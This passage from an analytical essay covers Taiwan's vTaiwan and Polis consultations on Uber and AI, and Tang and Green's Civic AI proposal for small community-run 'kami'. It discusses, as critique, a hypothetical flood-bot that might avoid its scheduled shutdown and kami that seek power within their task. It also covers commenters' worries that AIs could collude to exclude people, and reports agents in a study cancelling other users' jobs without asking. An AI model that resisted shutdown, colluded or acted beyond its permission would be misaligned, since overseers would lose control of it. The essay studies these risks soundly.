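This did not end the dispute. FPRI's *Uber’s Taiwan Trauma* (2017) recounts that a higher court ruled in February 2016 that Uber was in effect a taxi company, and that parliament raised the fines on its drivers that December to the highest in the world. The Taipei Times (2016) reported that the authorities could also order illegal operators to suspend business or close. Uber stopped its service on February 10, 2017, and six days later announced a deal that might let it return through car-rental companies.

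That arrangement lasted two years. The government overturned it in June 2019 amid strong pressure from the taxi industry, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Uber on the Brink Again in Taiwan* (2019). Uber complained in *Service Continues* that the ministry had excluded drivers, rental firms, consumers and platforms from its consultation. Uber had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the rule that settled its status came from a much less open process than vTaiwan. In October, Taiwan News reported, Uber agreed to work with "multipurpose" taxis, a licensed class whose drivers can tell passengers the fare in advance through an app. The change was hard on some drivers. In November, according to a drivers' alliance cited in the Taipei Times (2019), 7,000 to 8,000 of about 12,000 Uber drivers had taxi certificates, but only 2,000 to 3,000 of those had taxi plates for their cars.

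The outcome is close to what the two camps had agreed on in 2015. In an interview on archive.tw, Tang calls Uber "a legal taxi company" that now operates alongside local cooperatives. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2019) interviewed drivers who had worked through three phases of regulation. The drivers felt that the rules made their work legitimate, though the rules also changed the nature of the job. But Uber accepted these terms only after four years in which it faced fines and court rulings and withdrew from the market once. The consultation probably helped the government see which terms the public would support, while the fines and court rulings gave Uber a reason to accept them.

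### Deliberations on AI

In 2023 Taiwan's digital ministry and the Collective Intelligence Project launched public deliberations on how AI should behave or be governed, which they called alignment assemblies. Democracy Technologies quotes Tang as saying the purpose was to find out which AI risks people worried about most and tell industry experts.

The assemblies began with Polis, where 403 people had cast 8,591 votes by August 1. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* reports that, of those who voted on each statement, 95 percent agreed that AI-generated content should be labelled with its sources, and 92 percent agreed that public servants needed training before using AI in their work. Workshops in Taipei and Tainan followed, with 95 participants. More than 60 percent of them worked in digital technology or design, and about 87 percent were under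 50. The organisers acknowledged that most participants were volunteers from an earlier ideas competition, that many lacked the experience to judge AI's practical problems, and that nobody could guarantee the discussions would affect policy.

The ministry chose participants much more carefully for its March 2024 deliberation. Tang says the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, asking what it should do about threats to information integrity. Thousands of people volunteered, and the organisers chose 447 who together matched the population in gender, occupation and place of residence. On March 23 they met online in groups of about ten. Software kept the discussions moving, and Tang says participants had to convince the other nine people in their group before an idea could advance. Unlike Polis users, these participants could reply to one another, so the results are evidence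 for small-group deliberation rather than for Polis.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists the four questions. The first was whether stronger self-regulation by large platforms was preferable to stronger government supervision. The other three asked how platforms should use AI to analyse threats, help users protect the integrity of information, and raise standards. None mentions scam advertisements, but Tang describes them as the main concern. Tang recalls proposals to make a platform liable for a victim's full loss and to slow down its videos rather than censor them. Tang also says more than 85 percent of participants were happy with the final package and the rest could live with it.

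Taiwan's parliament passed the Digital Signature Act in May 2024 and the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July. The second law allows large fines for platforms that fail to remove verifiably fake and misleading material, such as videos in which celebrities seem to promote products, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*. Focus Taiwan reported in June 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had been fined NT$15 million for lack of transparency about its advertisers.

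Tang credits the law with a fall of more than 94 percent, but has given different accounts of what fell. In one talk, it was advertisements that impersonate people, over the law's first 12 months. In others, it was deepfake investment scams throughout 2025 or, more broadly, "deepfake scams". These measures differ because an advertisement may not lead to a successful fraud. Tang cites "official sources" but doesn't explain how they measured the change.

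Other figures show that online fraud remains very common. *台灣詐騙調查* (黃, 2026), a news report on a survey of fraud in Taiwan, says that 75 percent of people had encountered a scam in the past year, mostly on platforms such as LINE and Facebook. In July 2026, CNA's *數發部網路詐騙通報破百萬 下架成本降至每件111元* (2026) reported that the government's website had received more than a million reports of online scams in total, and that officials had had over 500,000 scam messages removed. These numbers are compatible with Tang's, since one kind of advertisement could have almost vanished while criminals moved to private messages, and a well-known reporting site attracts more reports. But they make it hard to accept Tang's broader statement that "the problem is solved" for anything beyond that kind of advertisement.

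The deliberation's effect is even harder to measure. Heavy fines might have cut scam advertisements just as much if officials had written the law alone. Tang says the display of public support convinced parliament. That is plausible, since lawmakers who confront large platforms can use evidence that ordinary citizens support them, and four months is very quick for such a law.

### Who takes part and what they agree on

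Participants in vTaiwan are self-selected, and Participedia notes that they are probably better educated and better off than the public. Tang replies that Polis measures the diversity of opinion, not how many people hold each view. vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* page gave participants the same explanation in 2015. This is a good answer if officials use Polis to find arguments and possible compromises. It fails when somebody quotes the percentages as public opinion, and it doesn't help people who never join, because Polis cannot map views that nobody has entered. The random invitations of 2024 dealt with much of this problem, though people still had to volunteer.

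Moats and Tseng question the opinion groups. The software found four groups on the first official day of the Uber consultation, three on the second and only two by the third. Statements that were more plainly pro- or anti-Uber then began to appear. Moats and Tseng say it is impossible to know whether displaying the groups encouraged people to take sides or the software detected a division that was already forming. Their own maps show many people agreeing with statements from the other camp, but these maps leave out disagree votes and so may understate the division.

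The design of Polis partly supports their criticism. The software always sorts participants into two to five groups, so it divides even a smooth spectrum of opinion into camps. The consensus score then gives each camp something close to a veto. The organisers also influenced the result by asking a nearly yes-or-no question and removing about half the statements. Small and colleagues say the removed statements were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, but accept that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis depends on well-meaning moderators.

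A system that rewards agreement may also reward vagueness. The Uber camps agreed that fair regulation was important but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. In 2023, 94 percent of voters supported using AI "with a positive attitude", which gives a regulator nothing to enforce. The method can also produce specific, more useful rules, such as compulsory insurance and labels for AI content.

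A later debate on Join, a government petition site, is harder to judge. MIT Technology Review describes a proposal to cane people convicted of drunk driving, sexual assault or child abuse. More than 10,000 people voted, and they split into three camps, one of which thought caning too mild. The statements they eventually agreed on were about prevention, such as fitting cars with alcohol locks. Supporters of Polis can say that the participants found a better question, which was how to prevent these crimes, but the people who wanted caning could fairly object that nobody answered whether to introduce it.

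Even a clear agreement does not bind the government. In 2016 about 450 citizens helped break a four-year deadlock over online alcohol sales by proposing that buyers pay by credit card and collect their orders from convenience stores. The government put the proposals into a bill, but a new administration withdrew all pending bills after taking office, and this one was never reintroduced. vTaiwan was "a tiger without teeth", according to Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create it.

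According to the organisers' own count on g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page*, vTaiwan had taken up 26 cases by February 2018, and 80 percent had led to "some decisive government action", which is a broad category. In a 2023 transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang credited vTaiwan with half a dozen laws, as well as regulations such as those on Uber.

Use of vTaiwan has also declined. Participedia counts about thirty cases by 2021, which implies only a handful in the three years after February 2018. Join has grown much larger, partly because agencies must give a reasoned response to any petition with 5,000 supporters. Bertelsmann Stiftung counts 13,853 proposals on Join by June 2022, of which 289 reached that threshold, but finds little deep discussion there. The government seems to have preferred Join, which was easier to run.

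### From ride-hailing to powerful AI

Taiwan could regulate Uber because the company's drivers and cars were on Taiwanese streets, where the police could stop them, and Uber had to accept the government's terms or leave. Meta is in a similar position when it sells advertisements to reach Taiwanese users. A foreign company developing superintelligence might need nothing from Taiwan, and if someone has already published a dangerous model's weights, there may be no company for the government to negotiate with.

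Taiwan also had time to correct its mistakes. It changed the rules for Uber in 2017 and again in 2019, and mistakes in them mostly caused lost income and inconvenience. A country might not get a second chance to write rules for an AI that can help people make biological weapons. Passengers also knew what a taxi ride was like, whereas the organisers of the 2023 workshops doubted that most of their participants understood AI well enough to analyse its problems in depth.

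Deliberation is more promising for questions about AI that depend on values. Citizens do not need to know how a deepfake works to decide whether the victim of a scam or the platform that sold the advertisement should bear the loss. But for their decision to take effect, a government must be willing to adopt it and strong enough to enforce it. The developer of a single dominant system could hold an excellent consultation and then drop the results, as Taiwan's government did with the alcohol bill, and voters could not remove the developer.

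## Plurality and Civic AI: Tang and Weyl's case for many locally governed systems

vTaiwan let citizens advise a government about technology that companies had already built. In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang want people to build different technology in the first place. They think investment has mostly gone into technology that works against democracy. AI that aims to automate all of society would take people out of decisions, centralize power and weaken the middle class. Speculative cryptocurrencies and addictive social media have instead pulled people apart. Weyl and Tang associate centralized AI with authoritarian rule and cryptocurrency with extreme individualism, and they reject both.

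Their alternative starts from the claim that society consists of overlapping groups. A nurse may also be a tenant and a Buddhist, and in each role she learns things that an official who sees her only as a citizen, or a company that sees her only as a customer, will miss. A single system tends to lose this knowledge because it has to fit everyone into the same categories. Weyl and Tang point out that many administrations already push people to change their customs and schooling to suit official forms. They hope that machine translation and prediction will let an office deal with many ways of life without making them uniform.

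The argument also depends on differences between people being useful. Weyl and Tang call collaboration the engine of social progress and diversity its fuel. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk given at Google DeepMind, Tang illustrates this with Taiwan's debate over same-sex marriage. One side was arguing about the rights of two individuals (*hūn*) and the other about kinship between families (*yīn*). Once people understood this, Taiwan could let couples marry without making their families kin. But the two sides cared about different things. If two groups want the same empty house, understanding each other doesn't let both of them have it.

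Weyl and Tang conclude that intelligence should grow through cooperation among people and their tools. One tool they recommend is quadratic voting, in which each person has a budget of credits and spends *v*² credits to cast *v* votes on an issue. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. This lets a minority that cares a lot outvote a majority that hardly cares, though each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last. The method fails if people can invent identities, since one person posing as ten can cast ten votes for 10 credits instead of 100. The programme therefore needs reliable digital identities, and Weyl and Tang want them to work without central surveillance.

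### Six principles of care

Tang later applied Plurality to AI with Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. In a podcast, Green and Tang (2025) announced a book on what they call the 6-Pack of Care. They launched the wider programme, Civic AI, at Oxford in March 2026 (RadicalxChange, *Civic AI Launches at Oxford*, 2026).

The programme draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care, which concerns how people notice and meet one another's needs. Tang thinks this suits AI because AI may work thousands of times faster than people. At that speed, nobody could foresee all the results of its actions, or step in each time it followed a rule literally but failed to serve its purpose. Care ethics relies more on a continuing relationship, in which the person receiving care can say whether it helped.

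Tang also separates "vertical" alignment, which is whether an AI loyally serves its owner, from "horizontal" alignment, which is whether many AIs help people and one another to cooperate. A commenter on the talk gave a good example of why loyalty is not enough: a tax-software company's AI might help it lobby to keep tax returns difficult. Civic AI is about the horizontal problem. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents it as a complement to technical alignment work. Its six principles ask the following of a system and the people who run it:

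- **Attentiveness.** Before choosing a goal, the builders find out what the people closest to the problem have noticed, using tools such as Polis.
- **Responsibility.** A published "engagement contract" sets out what the system may do, who answers for it, who can stop it, and how victims of its mistakes get compensation.
- **Competence.** The builders show that the system works. They test it beside the existing process before relying on it, keep a record of how it reaches decisions, and give it as few permissions as possible.
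- **Responsiveness.** People can appeal against decisions, and the community writes some of the tests that the system must pass.
- **Solidarity.** Users can move their records and contacts to another service, and separate systems warn one another of threats.
- **Symbiosis.** The system has fixed limits on its computing power, reach and data, and a date on which it shuts down. It may not widen its task without new consent.

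Tronto's scheme has five phases. Tang and Green added a sixth, symbiosis, because nothing in the first five would stop many caring systems from competing until one dominated the rest.

### A kami in a flooded town

In Civic AI, a kami is a small AI system that belongs to one community, which can inspect it, correct it and switch it off. The name comes from Shinto, where a kami may be the spirit of a particular river or tree.

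Tang and Green's main example is an imaginary "flood-bot" that pays out relief after a flood. Under its contract, as they describe it on the Civic AI website, the city must decide urgent claims within 48 hours. The bot must pause if denials exceed 25 percent in any district, and the city must withdraw a rule if appeals against it exceed 20 percent. A citizens' assembly has endorsed several ways for people to prove where they live. The team may leave out one of these, but it must publish its reasons and offer a substitute.

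Then the bot denies 31 percent of one district's claims in a day, including one from Elena, who has no paper lease. An oversight board of residents and experts pauses the bot and withdraws the rule, and the city compensates people from money it had set aside. The contract can also let a large enough group of affected residents stop the bot themselves. After six weeks, the bot's records go to the housing office and the city switches the bot off.

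Tang and Green suggest that a kami would accept this because its purpose ends when the community no longer needs it. But a limited purpose does not ensure that a system will stop. A flood-bot built to pay every valid claim would pay more of them if it could avoid being switched off in week six. Tang and Green acknowledge that a kami can seek power even within its own task, and that training may reward it for persisting, so they would have outsiders check its limits instead of relying on its own reports. This is sensible, but the city's safety then depends on the bot being too weak to get around the checks.

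The flood-bot also passes a housing problem that crosses the city's border to a "regional steward". Tang and Green say little more about it, so suppose that forty flooded families want to move into empty flats in the next town, whose own kami is keeping them for local people. The two systems have a treaty on sharing data and handling appeals, so they can quickly establish how many flats are empty and which families have jobs or relatives in the town. Some families may prefer to stay near their children's school. But if thirty families still want the twenty flats available, and the town still wants to keep them all, somebody has to decide who gets them.

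Tang's answer combines federation, in which the systems agree on common rules, with subsidiarity, which leaves each problem to the most local body that can solve it. A larger kami may bring the others together but does not set permanent policy. However, the town can refuse to open the flats if the regional steward can only hold a meeting, and a steward that can order the town to open them is a higher authority, at least on housing. Tang and Green leave open who would hold this authority, how it would become legitimate, and who decides what counts as local.

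### Communities that do wrong

The town might refuse because its residents dislike the families' religion, and a perfectly responsive kami would then carry out their prejudice. Tang and Green reply on the Civic AI website that basic rights come before deliberation, so an assembly cannot vote them away. They also exclude checkable facts, such as whether a vaccine works, from the search for common ground. People who feel coerced can take their data and leave, but leaving does little to help a family that has just lost its house.

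A right protects the families only if somebody outside the town can enforce it against the town's majority. Decentralization therefore needs constitutional limits, and a court or government strong enough to uphold them. That body needs limits too, or it becomes the single controller that decentralization was meant to prevent. Federal countries have long worked this way, though they often dispute where the limits lie. Tang and Green agree with Tronto that care works as a political ideal only where liberal democratic institutions already guarantee rights. This condition makes Civic AI more plausible, but less useful where those institutions are missing. Tang and Green accept that it still needs testing where states are weak or ethnic divisions are deep.

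Communities can also harm their neighbours by protecting themselves. Tang and Green cite a Reuters investigation which found that, after Taiwan made platforms liable for scam ads, Meta redirected the ads to nearby places without such rules. Japan is now hurrying to pass a similar law. Tang and Green see this as proof that good rules spread. They may be right, but people in Japan were exposed to more scams in the meantime.

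### When everyone has a separate agent

Even well-meaning communities may have systems that coordinate badly. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single AI agent that served every user (a "coordinator") with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings with up to five recent models, usually 20 times for each arrangement. The users wanted different things, and there was never enough for everyone. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients shared a full clinic calendar, and groups of people shared a food order or a booking.

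In three of the settings, these were the average scores for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order:

| Setting | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents that could message one another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Code queue | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
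| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

For the shared orders and bookings, the researchers measured whether the group's final choice met one user's explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In the shared orders, the agent that completed the purchase was nearly always sent the request, but received it in time in only 47 to 67 percent of cases.

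Paliskara and colleagues then tried to repair the teams. A lead agent improved results with the computing budget at every team size, which supports putting one agent in charge. In the clinic, however, they kept the agents separate and gave them all the same instructions, such as booking an urgent patient before ending the call. Opus 5 teams rose to 95.3 percent, well above the coordinator. In the code queue, Opus 5 agents that knew a common order of priority did about as well as a team with a lead. Both setups are close to what Tang means by federation, and the results suggest that separate agents can work well under good common rules.

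But the simulated users had not negotiated any rules beforehand and could not meet to revise them afterwards. Two towns that deal with each other every year might do better, or old grudges might make cooperation harder. The coordinator was also impartial and knew what everyone wanted. Critics of a single system worry about a controller with aims of its own, which *Worse Together* did not test. Its results are better evidence of the problems divided control can cause. The flooded families, for example, might spend a week in a school gym while the two kami exchange messages about empty flats.

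### Slow people and fast machines

The towns would also need time to agree, and AI systems may act much faster than the towns can meet. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Tang and Green propose two lanes. Citizens deliberate slowly about rights, limits and the conditions for a pause, and the kami then acts at machine speed within those limits. They compare this to a constitution, which changes slowly while officials make daily decisions under it.

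This approach works quite well for the flood-bot. If the bot handled 1,000 claims a day in Elena's district, it would wrongly deny at most 310 people before the board stopped it, and the city could pay them the next morning. The approach works less well when a mistake cannot be undone, or when the citizens did not foresee the danger when they set the limits.

### A few models behind many kami

Thousands of kami might also rely on very similar models. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, a talk at the Civic AI conference, Buterin (2026) warned that most people now speak through a few models and that developers generally train even open models on the outputs of those few. The world has perhaps twenty models, he said, "that really are more like three". A quirk shared by those few could pull the whole world in one direction.

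A small experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) illustrates one drawback of uniformity. Nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. They could complete eight jobs only if they split up in the right numbers. When all nine learned that one service had just worked and chose it, the other went unused. If they had known the capacities, each could have chosen the better service with probability 0.81, and together they would have completed an average of 7.29 jobs. Kami in different towns would have different instructions and records, so they would probably vary more than these agents did.

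Tang replies that a community need not depend on any supplier, and describes a kami that runs on an ordinary laptop, keeps its memory with the people it serves, and can switch underlying models. One such system, jdd-kami, runs on a small computer in Tang's carry-on luggage and wrote the article that Tang introduced in *Democracy Needs AI That Listens*. This design works well against a company that raises its prices or cuts off service, but it answers Buterin less well, because a town that replaces one model with a closely related one keeps most of the same blind spots.

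Civic AI's *Inside the Kami* adds a technical case for small, specialised systems. It draws on Yann LeCun's work on specialised AI and on Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" that predicts what is true without pursuing goals. It also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem that no algorithm is best for every class of problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, and the ones people actually have share a lot of structure, so one general system could still beat most specialists at them.

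### Cooperation and defence

A kami's limits don't restrain a system that somebody else builds without limits. Commenters on Tang's DeepMind talk raised this problem. One argued that systems which seek power tend to gain it, and that several powerful AIs might make a deal that excludes people. Another doubted that limited systems could be a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, because any group of AIs that dropped its limits would have a huge advantage. A third was less sure, reasoning that updating a very large network takes a lot of energy, so many specialised learners might be more efficient than one giant.

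Tang allows that AI may improve very fast. In a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, Tang defended what the Civic AI website calls a "foomer-not-doomer" position ("foom" is slang for AI rapidly improving itself). On the same website, Tang and Green argue that thousands of different local systems would be harder to capture than one, since there would be no central switch or universal rulebook to subvert. They call this partial protection and do not guarantee that it would work. Variety does help against an attack designed for one target, but a superintelligence might design a thousand attacks as easily as one. Tang and Green also call an unlimited AI an incoherent goal, because care is always for someone or something in particular. That is a reason not to build one, but it would not stop a developer who has no interest in care.

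Tang agreed that unlimited AI systems would win where attack is easier than defence. Tang's most direct reply, taken from Buterin, is that d/acc aims to change those conditions so that limited, cooperative systems can survive. Plurality therefore depends on Buterin's most doubtful premise, that people can make defence outpace offence.

The two programmes fit together fairly well. Both want many people to control AI, and Plurality's *Endorsements* include one from Buterin. His defences are most useful against people who will not cooperate. An air filter, for example, removes a virus without the neighbours' help. Kami depend on neighbours who keep their treaties, but unlike an air filter, they offer a way to share twenty flats among thirty families.

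Buterin's cryptography might help with the flats. At Oxford he described sealed computations in which an AI stand-in for each person can read everyone's private information but reveals only a decision. The towns could compare medical and financial records this way without showing them to each other. They would still have to agree beforehand on whose need counts most.

They differ more over how closely people should supervise an AI. Buterin wants the user to steer it constantly, like a bicycle. Tang and Green would let a kami decide thousands of claims on its own once citizens have set its limits. Elena would get her money sooner from a kami that works, but if it wrongly refuses her claim, she may have to wait until the board notices that enough of her neighbours have been refused too.
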